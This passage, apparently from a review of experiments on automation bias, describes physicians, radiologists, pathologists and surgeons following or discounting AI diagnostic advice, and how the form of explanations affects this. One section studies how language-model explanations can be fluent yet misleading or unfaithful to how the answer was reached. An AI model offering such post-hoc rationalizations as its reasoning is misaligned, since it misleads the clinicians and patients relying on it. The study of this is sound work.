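A follow-up trial in 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a warning about the accuracy of AI advice. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and this time everyone's advice contained errors in three cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The researchers averaged ratings from three language models of different families to produce it. The group that saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher than the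 other (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The traffic light may work less well on errors that a language model makes on its own. The researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's advice, so the three rating models were unlikely to make the same ones. But when a language model makes its own error, other models trained on similar text may make the same error and rate the bad advice green.

### Labels that outlasted the evidence

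In practice, doctors often find out what happened to their patients, which they cannot do when reading a vignette. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two experiments to test whether this experience helps doctors recognize a faulty tool. They recruited physicians through Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers.

The physicians imagined treating a fictitious rare disease, "Lyndsay syndrome", with a drug still under development. They saw 60 patients one at a time, in random order. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as "lowly sensitive". For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were worthless because the recovery rates were the same for both groups. In the first experiment, 70 per cent recovered with the drug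 and 20 per cent without it. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70 per cent recovered with or without it.

At the end, the physicians rated from 0 to 100 how effective the drug was for each kind of patient. Vinas and colleagues define the correct rating as the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
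| Drug use, "highly sensitive" patients | 89% | 78% |
| Drug use, "lowly sensitive" patients | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "lowly sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own choices made the labels look accurate. At those rates of drug use, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" ones, because more of the former got an effective drug. The labels would have seemed accurate to a physician who kept a rough count of recoveries. Comparing treated patients with different labels would have been more useful, but it provided little evidence, since a typical physician treated only about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. In two groups of that size with the same true recovery rate, the observed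 rates will differ by 15 percentage points or more over a quarter of the time. A physician who began with some trust in the AI could therefore reasonably have kept a little of it.

This defence does not work for the second experiment. A typical physician there left about 25 patients untreated and saw about 18 of them recover, the same proportion as among those who got the drug. The physicians still rated the drug as at least moderately effective. Their ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, which is the recovery rate among treated patients. Many physicians may therefore have reported how often patients recovered after taking the drug, without subtracting the recoveries that would have happened anyway. That would explain why they believed the drug worked, but not why their ratings differed by 20 points between the labels.

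The effect probably has little to do with AI. In an earlier study by the same group, anonymous internet users made the same mistakes on the same task with the same kind of wrong labels, although the researchers had not presented the labels as the work of an AI. In the first physician experiment, how often physicians gave the drug did not depend significantly on their general attitudes to AI or on how reliable they thought this AI was. But neither experiment included a group that received the labels from a hospital committee or a textbook. The simplest explanation is that people trust an official-looking classification, whatever its source, and then collect evidence in a way that protects it.

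The physicians also had no patient histories and no information about whether anyone had validated the AI. Vinas and colleagues suspect the physicians assumed it had already passed its tests, as doctors often do when a hospital introduces a new system. They add that most physicians learn to follow established protocols unless they have a strong reason not to.

### Seven per cent and 60.6 per cent

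The experiments report very different rates of over-reliance, partly because they count different things. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports 7 per cent in pathology, while a study of robotic surgery reports 60.6 per cent.

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Each expert judged 20 images alone, then judged them again two weeks later with an AI's estimates on the screen. The estimates came from a working model, so the errors were its own and not planted by the researchers. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

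An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25 per cent as the true figure, because direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least that share of tumour cells. In 38 of the 560 assisted judgments (7 per cent), an expert who had been right alone moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In 29 others, correct AI advice moved an expert from the wrong side to the right one. By this count the AI's advice did slightly more harm than good, even though the experts' average error fell with its help, from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 when they had no time limit.

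Some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. A pathologist who puts a sample at 24 per cent one day may put it at 27 a fortnight later without any advice. Every expert worked alone first and with the AI second, and no group did the task twice unaided, so the experiment cannot separate this ordinary variation from the AI's influence, either in the 38 changes or in the 29 improvements.

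The surgical study, by Morais, Godbole and colleagues, appeared in *Surgical Endoscopy* in 2026. STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), a summary in a newsletter for surgeons, reports that 19 surgeons looked at 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder operations. Overlays on the frames suggested where to cut. The researchers had made the overlays, but the surgeons thought they came from an AI. Surgeons accepted 60.6 per cent of the wrong overlays (43 of 71) and 76.9 per cent of the correct ones. Overall, they made the right decision 65.4 per cent of the time.

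Those percentages imply about 160 correct overlays, of which the surgeons accepted about 123. Adding the 71 wrong overlays gives about 231 decisions, so the 43 errors make up 19 per cent of the total. That figure is the one to compare with the pathologists' 7 per cent, which is also a share of all decisions. The comparison is still not fair, because the 43 include any wrong overlay that a surgeon would have agreed with anyway, while Rosbach and colleagues counted only cases in which the expert had first been right.

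The pathologists gave way to wrong advice in 7 per cent of all decisions. Converting this to a share of the cases in which an expert who was right alone then met wrong advice requires the number of such cases. If there were 80, the experts gave way in 38 of them, or 48 per cent. If there were 200, they gave way in 19 per cent. The 7 per cent figure is compatible with either rate, but the higher one would be much more worrying.

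Rosbach and colleagues note that older studies in other medical fields found rates of 6 to 11 per cent by their method of counting. They also cite a 2017 meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera, in which wrong advice made a wrong decision 26 per cent more likely. This is a relative increase, which would raise an error rate of 20 per cent to about 25 per cent, so it can't be compared directly with either of the other two measures.

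The surgeons accepted 76.9 per cent of the good overlays and 60.6 per cent of the bad ones, a gap of only 16 points. If they had been unable to tell good overlays from bad, they would have accepted both at the same rate. Accepting every overlay would have been right about 69 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the surgeons were, because they rejected enough good advice to cancel the benefit of rejecting some bad advice.

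### Experience, confidence and time pressure

The best-known evidence on experience comes from a 2023 mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes it in detail. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed the category suggested on screen came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

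| Radiologists | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups scored almost equally well when the AI's suggestion was correct, but their scores diverged when it was wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The drops somewhat overstate the harm of wrong advice because they compare it with correct advice. A radiologist working alone would probably score between the two columns.

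The pathologists showed a similar pattern. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on a scale from 0, where the pathologist ignored the AI's estimate, to 1, where the pathologist adopted it fully. The average was 0.51. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up in experience. Pathologists with over 15 years in the field were three steps above those with under five, so they relied on the AI about 0.18 less.

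Experts' confidence was related to their reliance on the AI in opposite ways, depending on when the researchers asked about it. Experts who felt surer of their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, by 0.03 for each point on a five-point scale, a result of borderline statistical significance. Experts who felt surer while using the AI relied on it more, by 0.08 per point. It is unclear whether confidence increased reliance or the reverse, since agreeing with the AI may itself make people feel confident. Either way, an expert who feels confident while using the AI has not necessarily checked its answer.

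Time pressure also increased average reliance, from 0.48 to 0.54. On half of the images in each round, a countdown gave the experts ten seconds. Rosbach and colleagues interpret part of this increase as anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees influences their later judgments. For every 10-point change in the AI's figure, the final estimate moved by about 4.1 points without a time limit and 4.8 points under the countdown.

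Correct judgments became wrong equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 cases each. In those cases, the estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes the errors more severe. Their evidence is weak, because the errors varied so widely within each set of 19 that chance could easily produce a difference of eight points. The evidence for the rise in reliance is stronger because it draws on all the assisted judgments.

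Telling people that a tool is unreliable may not protect them from its errors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review for ultrasound specialists, cites work on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after learning that the system was unreliable.

### Experts who discount the machine

Other experiments found that experts trusted AI too little. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, surveyed 372 primary care physicians in Denmark about invented patients who might have a urinary tract infection. The physicians estimated the probability of infection from the symptoms, then revised it after seeing a test result. Some saw the result of a dipstick, a familiar urine test, and others a prediction from an AI tool. The researchers set the same accuracy for both and told the physicians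 what it was.

Physicians revised their estimates 41 per cent less in response to an AI prediction than to an equally informative dipstick result. Where the dipstick would have shifted an estimate by 20 points, the AI prediction shifted it by roughly 12. About a third of the physicians largely ignored the AI.

Physicians also gave too little weight to the AI's negative results and prescribed more antibiotics after them than after negative dipsticks. Both tests were better at ruling an infection out than at confirming one, but physicians allowed for this only with the dipstick. At its usually reported accuracy, the dipstick detects 81 per cent of infections and gives a negative result for 58 per cent of patients without one. A positive result therefore multiplies the odds of infection by about 1.9 (0.81 ÷ 0.42), while a negative one divides them by about 3 (0.58 ÷ 0.19). For a patient with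 an even chance of infection, a positive result raises the probability to 66 per cent and a negative one lowers it to 25 per cent.

When the physicians saw both results, they made the opposite mistake. The researchers told some of them that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, but these physicians still revised their estimates in response to the dipstick result almost as much as if it had been new information. Human readers therefore risk counting the same evidence twice, which can also happen with Pareschi's formula.

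Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos found a related effect among education experts in a 2026 study in *PNAS Nexus*. According to a news report by Parker (2026), in *Humans Monitoring AI*, the experts reviewed recommended grades for the same student work. The researchers told some experts that an algorithm had recommended the grades and others that a human grader had. When a recommended grade was lower than the expert would have given, the expert raised it more if told it came from an AI. The resulting gap in grading was 22 per cent larger under the AI label. The trade magazine *Medical Economics* says that roughly 75 per cent of studies on the subject find this sort of distrust and that it is strongest among highly trained experts.

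These results are compatible with the high rates of over-reliance. The Danish physicians discounted the AI, but most still moved towards its prediction, and they would have moved towards a wrong prediction too. General distrust makes an expert accept less advice, both right and wrong. It would have lowered the surgeons' acceptance rates for both correct and incorrect overlays without necessarily widening the gap between the two rates, and only a wider gap would mean that the surgeons had become better at judging the overlays.

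The tasks also differed. The Danish physicians could compare the AI with a test they had used for years, and they had already committed to an estimate. The physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues were treating a disease that doesn't exist, and the AI's label was the only thing they knew about each patient.

### Errors on paper and errors in practice

Most of these experts were judging invented or archived cases, so their mistakes could not harm a patient. Real responsibility might make them check more carefully, as Mosier's pilots reported, or a crowded clinic might leave them less time to check. A wrong suggestion during a consultation could also change which questions the doctor asks, and vignettes can't show this because they supply the findings in advance. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from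 2026, tested suggestions that appeared while physicians were still questioning a simulated patient.

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own. How often experts accept an invented mistake depends on how plausible researchers make it. Rosbach and colleagues used a working model partly to avoid this problem. Leon and colleagues also used working models, in a cardiac surgery study that *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes. Surgeons rated five language models' answers to 15 complex scenarios and could revise their ratings after seeing experts' reference answers. They changed 7.57 per cent of ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.59 per cent the other way. So the surgeons had at first approved some plausible but wrong reasoning that no researcher had planted, although the reference answers may also have persuaded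 them to reject a few sound alternatives.

These experiments differ from practice most in how often the AI is wrong. Advice was wrong in half of the cases for Qazi's flawed-advice group, in 30 per cent of the later mammograms and in about 31 per cent of the surgical overlays. No hospital would knowingly keep a tool that was wrong this often. Multiplying the surgeons' 60.6 per cent by a more realistic error rate of, say, 2 per cent would suggest that experts follow wrong advice in only about 1.2 per cent of cases.

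That calculation assumes that people catch rare errors as often as common ones, and there is good reason to doubt it. *The digital scalpel*, a paper on innovation in surgery, cites research from aviation, nuclear power and process control in which operators who trusted a system enough became less able to detect its errors. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* lists reduced effort among the causes. A radiologist who has checked 200 correct suggestions has seen little benefit from checking, while the radiologists in the mammography study had only ten correct suggestions before the errors began.

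Rare errors can do less damage in total even if they are harder to catch. If a tool is wrong in 300 of 1,000 cases and doctors accept 60 per cent of its errors, they make 180 mistakes by following it. If another tool is wrong in only 20 of 1,000 cases, but doctors are so used to its success that they accept 90 per cent of its errors, they make 18. The second tool is much safer overall, but when it gives a wrong recommendation for a patient, the doctor has only a 10 per cent chance of catching it, compared with 40 per cent for the first tool.

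The 90 per cent figure is invented, and small experiments are poorly suited to measuring the real one. The surgeons saw 71 wrong overlays in about 231 decisions. If the tool erred only 2 per cent of the time, researchers would need about 3,550 decisions to collect as many errors, or nearly 190 from each of the 19 surgeons.

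## Experiments on the form of the explanation

Designers often attach an explanation to an AI's advice, hoping it will help experts notice when the advice is wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that this works only when the explanation makes the advice easier to check. In their account, people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it, so over-reliance is partly a choice, not just a lapse of attention.

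Suppose a piece of advice has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, following wrong advice causes a loss of 100 units, and a check catches 80 per cent of errors. The check is worth 0.10 × 100 × 0.80 = 8 units. An expert will skip the check if it takes 12 units of effort, but will do it if an explanation reduces the effort to 5.

An explanation can also lead an expert to skip a worthwhile check. If fluent reasoning convinces the expert that the chance of error is only 5 per cent, the check seems to be worth 4 units, and the expert skips it even if it takes only 5 units of effort. Experts have a better reason to skip the check when the tool is very reliable. At a true error rate of 2 per cent, the check is worth only 1.6 units, which may be why people catch fewer errors when errors are rare. The calculation also assumes that the expert cares about the whole loss. If the patient bears most of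 it and the doctor counts only 40 of the 100 units, the original check is worth 3.2 units to the doctor.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five online experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and this route went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

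The highlighted route reduced over-reliance in the largest maze, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, because solving it unaided took far more work than following a coloured line. The route did not measurably reduce over-reliance in small and medium-sized mazes. Written directions ("left, up, right") were no better than no explanation. In another version, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody followed the wrong suggestions, although only 15 people saw this version. People also followed fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

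*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only as far as they let people verify the AI's answer. A route through a maze is unusually easy to verify, because anyone can follow it and a wrong route always crosses a wall. Fok and Weld tabulated 29 earlier comparisons and noted whether a person and an AI together did better than either did alone. The pair did better in all five comparisons where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, the pair also did better when the person saw just the AI's answer and a confidence score. Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public, which could have influenced their judgment, and the five successes all came from mazes and question-answering.

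### Radiologists and three kinds of advice

A diagnosis is harder to check than a route through a maze. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the format of the advice affects how accurately radiologists diagnose. In late 2025, 101 radiologists in the United States each diagnosed 20 real cases from an image quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed in their own diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

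One group of 24 worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The first was a diagnosis of about 60 words with little or no reasoning. The second was a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short comment on each. The third was a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, about as long as the list. The researchers left GPT-4's errors in place.

| | Bare diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step |
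|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| GPT-4's accuracy | 75% | 65% (first item), 80% (whole list) | 80% |
| Gain over no AI, in points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.8 to 11.8 | −4.0 to 9.0 | 5.3 to 19.2 |
| Followed right advice | 81.2–90.1% | 75.0–87.7% | 90.8–94.0% |
| Followed wrong advice | 25.0–30.6% | 63.3–80.0% | 30.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 69.4–75.0% | 20.0–36.7% | 69.6% |

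The last three rows show ranges because Spitzer and colleagues reported advice with a correct explanation separately from advice with a flawed one. For the list, "advice" means the first item. Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than the group without AI. It also outperformed the diagnosis-only group by 7.2 points (confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) and the list group by 9.7 (3.2 to 16.3).

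The list did worst, although it looks most like a doctor's own differential diagnosis. Its first item was wrong in seven of the 20 cases, and in three of those the right diagnosis was second. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so readers stop thinking of others. This could explain why a radiologist missed a diagnosis that was not on the list, but not why one would pass over the second item. GPT-4's comments may have contributed, because in the published example they gave a reason to doubt each diagnosis below the first, which a radiologist could have used to justify stopping there.

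Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. The comparison with the list supports this, but the comparison with the bare diagnosis does not, because radiologists followed wrong advice about equally often with or without detailed reasoning. The step-by-step group did better than the bare-diagnosis group because it received correct advice more often and, for the most part, followed it more often.

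Flaws in the reasoning also had little effect. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, radiologists followed it 90.8 per cent of the time if its step-by-step explanation was correct and 94.0 per cent if the explanation was flawed. Some may have recognised the diagnosis as right and ignored the explanation. But if they had used the steps to decide whether to accept the advice, flawed steps should have made them accept it less often.

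### How much came from better advice

GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. That one extra case could account for much of the 7.2-point difference between the two groups. If radiologists are right 90 per cent of the time when the advice is right and 30 per cent when it is wrong, one more correct diagnosis in 20 cases adds 0.05 × (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.03, or 3 points, to their accuracy.

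For the list, the size of the problem depends on what counts as accurate advice. The first item was right in only 13 cases, three fewer than with step-by-step reasoning. By the same calculation, this difference would account for 9 points of the 9.7-point gap. But the right diagnosis was somewhere on the list in 16 cases, the same number as with step-by-step reasoning, so a radiologist who considered every item had equally good advice.

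Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this problem in two ways. First, they used a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high in the step-by-step group as in the bare-diagnosis group, and 2.8 times as high as in the list group. However, this adjustment treats all wrong advice alike, and GPT-4 may have made its mistakes on harder cases in one format than in another.

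They then kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, in both diagnosis and explanation. Radiologists scored 94.0 per cent on these cases with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8 with the list, 89.6 with the bare diagnosis and 77.6 without AI. The step-by-step format no longer had a significant advantage. Spitzer and colleagues object that this analysis leaves out the cases in which the advice made the most difference. The percentages also suggest that only eight of the 20 cases remained, and these were easy, so the analysis could have missed a real benefit.

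The radiologists may also have differed between groups. Each group had 23 to 30 people, and nobody measured their accuracy without AI beforehand. After adjusting for experience and skills, Spitzer and colleagues still found that the step-by-step group did better than the group without AI, but its lead over the groups given the other two formats was no longer significant at the 5 per cent level. A better test would keep GPT-4's diagnosis for each case the same and change only the text around it.

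The radiologists in all four groups, even the step-by-step group, were less accurate than GPT-4 alone. No format therefore passed Fok and Weld's test, which requires a person and an AI together to do better than either does alone.

### Explanations that misled

Earlier medical experiments mostly used pictures as explanations. In one by Jabbour, Sjoding, Wiens and colleagues (Medical Xpress, 2023), 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged cases of respiratory failure. An AI rated whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map that marked the areas of the X-ray behind the rating. The main result was that biased AI could fool clinicians even when they saw explanations (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). A heat map shows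 where an AI found its evidence but not how it interpreted that evidence. A bright patch over the lungs is compatible with all three diseases, so the clinician still has to read the X-ray.

In a 2022 American trial, 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI that was wrong on two of them. Some physicians saw boxes around the suspicious areas, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison. When the advice was right, physicians with boxes made the correct diagnosis 92.8 per cent of the time, against 85.3 per cent for those with the comparison image. When it was wrong, the boxes did not make the error easier to catch. The figures were 23.6 and 26.1 per cent, a difference that chance could easily produce. Physicians with boxes also spent less time on the advice and were quicker to go along with it, whether or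 not it was right.

*Fool Me Once?* (2024) also tested written explanations, with 85 doctors and medical students reading chest X-rays. Text alone led to over-reliance. The most useful format was text combined with an image map, perhaps because participants could compare the words with the marked area.

Experiments since 2025 have mostly used language models, whose explanations are fluent even when they are wrong. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main clinical training were given 25 multiple-choice questions about diagnosis. A third of the students had no AI explanations, a third had correct ones, and a third had plausible but misleading ones that the researchers had constructed. *Study* (Solan, 2026) reports that the groups answered 21, 23 and 9 per cent of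 the questions correctly, respectively.

Without an explanation, the students did about as well as someone guessing among five options. Those given misleading explanations did much worse than that because each explanation supported a particular wrong answer. They chose that answer in about 64 per cent of their responses, compared with about 20 per cent for students without explanations. Correct and misleading explanations both made students more confident. The average confidence rating on a three-point scale was 1.42 without an explanation, 1.90 with a correct one and 1.92 with a misleading one.

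The correct explanations helped surprisingly little. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) suggests that ready-made answers keep students from thinking a case through. That might prevent them from learning, but it wouldn't stop them from copying a correct answer. The correct explanations may have indicated their answer less clearly than the misleading ones did. The trial had no group that saw the AI's answer without an explanation, so it cannot separate the harm caused by the reasoning from the harm caused by the answer.

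In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 257 medical students in China to choose a drug in 15 cases, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o, which was right 73.4 per cent of the time. Only some students saw an explanation with the advice. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong.

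Explanations added 6.3 points when the AI was right, which was 73.4 per cent of the time, and took away 4.9 points when it was wrong, for an average gain of 3.3 points. With those effects, they would do more harm than good only if the AI were right less than 44 per cent of the time. Another draft of the study, *AI Transparency Paradox*, reports a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6, which would reduce the average gain to about 1.9 points.

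The results for capable students who were suitably unsure of themselves differed from the average and matter more for expert tools. Khanna and colleagues found that these students gained 3.6 points from explanations of right advice and lost 12.4 from explanations of wrong advice, a net loss of about 0.7 points at GPT-4o's accuracy. They had more correct judgments to lose than their weaker classmates did. Experienced doctors might have better grounds than these students for rejecting a bad argument.

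Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, found some evidence that the form of an explanation affects how much people rely on the AI. In their first experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether photographs showed melanoma, a skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Some saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence score. Others also saw a heat map, similar images, or an explanation from a language model. The language model's explanations had the largest effect both when the AI was right, raising accuracy by 13.4 points, and when it was wrong, lowering it by 21.1 points. The prediction and score alone raised accuracy by 8.6 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 14.6 when it was wrong.

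In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed a wider range of skin diseases. Wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy, whichever explanation came with it. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes their expertise as a firewall. But only 11.5 per cent of the physicians' first-choice diagnoses were right without AI, so there were few correct answers for wrong advice to change. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have relied on bad advice without any change in accuracy. Medical students doing the same task depended on the AI more, which gives some independent support to the idea that expertise protects against bad advice.

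The physicians were no more accurate with language-model explanations than with a prediction and score. Their accuracy rose 17.7 points with the explanations and 25.8 points with the prediction and score, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the explanations did bring their confidence closer to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49 between the two, compared with 0.08 without AI. This is useful because a doctor who knows which diagnoses are uncertain can order a test or ask a colleague.

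### Confidence scores, cautious wording and sources

A confidence score can help an expert decide which advice to check. In the earlier example, an error leads to a loss of 100 units and a check catches 80 per cent of errors. The check is therefore worth 24 units when the advice has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, but only 1.6 units when the chance is 2 per cent. With a score for each case, the expert can check the first carefully and skip the second. This requires the score to be calibrated, meaning that when the AI shows 70 per cent confidence, it is right in about 70 per cent of cases.

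Khanna and colleagues found that explanations can do more harm when the AI also shows probabilities. Half of their students saw a single recommended drug, and half saw the AI's top two choices with percentages, such as 70 per cent for atorvastatin and 30 per cent for fenofibrate. When the AI was wrong, adding an explanation lowered performance by 3.1 points among students who saw one drug and by 6.6 points among those who saw two. Khanna and colleagues think that the percentages create doubt, which a persuasive explanation then resolves in favour of the wrong drug. Alternatively, students who see two options may stop considering the other three.

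The traffic-light warnings in the 2026 trial of nudges did help physicians, perhaps because the ratings came from other language models, which made them more like a second opinion. In Khanna's experiment, the same AI supplied the advice, the percentages and the explanation.

Asking physicians to think about their trust in an AI may not be enough to prevent over-reliance. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* describes a study in which some physicians completed a trust-calibration step when using an AI's list of possible diagnoses. They diagnosed no more accurately than the others, and they overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30 per cent. They received no warning when they trusted the AI too much.

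A tool can also express doubt in words. Khanna and colleagues point out that people who are unsure tend to hesitate and hedge, which gives listeners a clue, while a language model can write equally fluently whether it is right or wrong. Instructing a model to sound cautious would restore this clue only if the model hedged more often when it was wrong. Suppose an AI is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and it hedges in 60 per cent of its wrong answers and 20 per cent of its right ones. A hedged answer then has a 25 per cent chance of being wrong, and an unhedged one has a chance of about 5 per cent. If the AI hedged in 60 per cent of both, hedged and unhedged answers would each have a 10 per cent chance of being wrong.

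Of the displays, links to sources best fit the theory that over-reliance depends on how much effort checking takes, provided they lead to the relevant sentence. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that answers a question about Albert Einstein's birthplace and highlights a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that names Ulm, so the reader can confirm the answer at a glance. A link to a whole biography would support the same answer, but readers would have to search for the sentence, and many would not bother.

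Highlighting helps much less when the answer is a judgment. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The reviewer goes on to call the film terrible, but an expert who checked only the highlighted passage would see no sign of the error.

Ong and colleagues mention OpenEvidence, a platform for clinicians that bases its answers on published medical research. A doctor can use such a source to confirm that immunoglobulin treats Guillain-Barré syndrome, but can't learn from a journal article whether the patient has it. The evidence that quoted sources improve decisions also comes mainly from trivia and encyclopedia questions, which people can answer by finding the right sentence.

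### Whether the written reasoning is the model's own

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it records how the model actually reached its answer. Many explanations are not faithful, although step-by-step reasoning looks like such a record. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, an image classifier made the diagnosis and a separate language model then wrote reasons for it, so those reasons could not have been a record of how the classifier reached the diagnosis.

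Spitzer's published example raises a similar doubt. A 59-year-old woman had a mass in an eye that had been blind for years, along with signs of cancer in her liver, lymph nodes and spine. GPT-4's step-by-step answer begins with the diagnosis, an eye melanoma that had spread, and then lists the findings that support it. GPT-4 writes its text in order, so the steps it wrote after the diagnosis could not have produced it. They justify the diagnosis, and may or may not match the calculation that led to it.

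Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning matters less than whether the expert can check the answer. People also often reach a conclusion quickly and work out the reasons later, and those reasons can still be good. The melanoma example shows how an expert can check an explanation without knowing whether it is faithful. One of GPT-4's steps has the heading "Pathological Confirmation", but the case description includes no laboratory result. Surgeons had removed the eye, partly to obtain tissue for diagnosis. A radiologist can spot the error by comparing the step with the case description, without knowing how GPT-4 works.

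Faithfulness matters more when the real cause of the answer is missing from the explanation. Suppose an AI has learned that X-rays from a portable machine usually come from very sick patients, and it predicts pneumonia partly because of the machine. If its explanation mentions only a shadow in the lung, a doctor can confirm the shadow and never learn about the machine. A faithful explanation would reveal the problem, so the doctor could watch for it with other patients too. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations can help people learn over time what an AI does well and badly.

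Checking each step also works poorly when the steps are matters of degree. Xu and colleagues found that their language model rarely invented signs of disease, but it often cited signs that were only partly present or hard to see. In one case, it supported a wrong diagnosis of melanoma by noting that the mole was asymmetrical. Few moles are perfectly symmetrical, so a doctor could accept that step and still have little reason to accept the diagnosis.

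Even true and precise steps may not justify the conclusion. An AI might explain a diagnosis of appendicitis by saying that the patient has pain in the lower right abdomen and a fever, and that appendicitis causes both. A doctor can confirm all three statements in a minute. But Crohn's disease also causes both, and if the findings are equally probable under either disease, the likelihood ratio is 1 and they give no reason to prefer appendicitis. Fok and Weld describe the same difficulty with a maze that has three exits. A valid route to one exit doesn't show that it is the nearest, because the person also needs to see the routes to the other two.

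## Experiments on who answers first and on machine-written synthesis

Designers also choose when the expert sees a tool's advice. Experts who answer first can compare the advice with their own independent opinion, which might protect against over-reliance, but they have to work through the whole case without help. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared answering first with seeing the advice first among 70 American clinicians, 39 of them residents (doctors still in specialist training).

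The trial ran from December 2024 to January 2025 and used GPT-4 with a long set of standing instructions. Each clinician had an hour to work through up to six vignettes. The 27 clinicians in the AI-first group pasted each case into the tool and saw its five ranked diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before answering. The 43 in the AI-second group first answered using conventional resources such as Google and PubMed. They then pasted the case and their answers into the tool, read its analysis, and kept or revised their answers.

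The tool also wrote a synthesis of the two opinions in a table that listed each diagnosis, marked whether it came from the clinician, the AI or both, and gave a short critique with the evidence for and against it. The AI-second group saw the table automatically, while the AI-first group could ask for it. Two physicians who did not know who had written the answers graded them on a 19-point scale.

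| | Average score | Gain over conventional resources, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources | 75% | |
| AI second | 82% | 6.8 (4.0 to 9.6) |
| AI first | 85% | 9.9 (4.7 to 15) |
| AI alone | 87% | |

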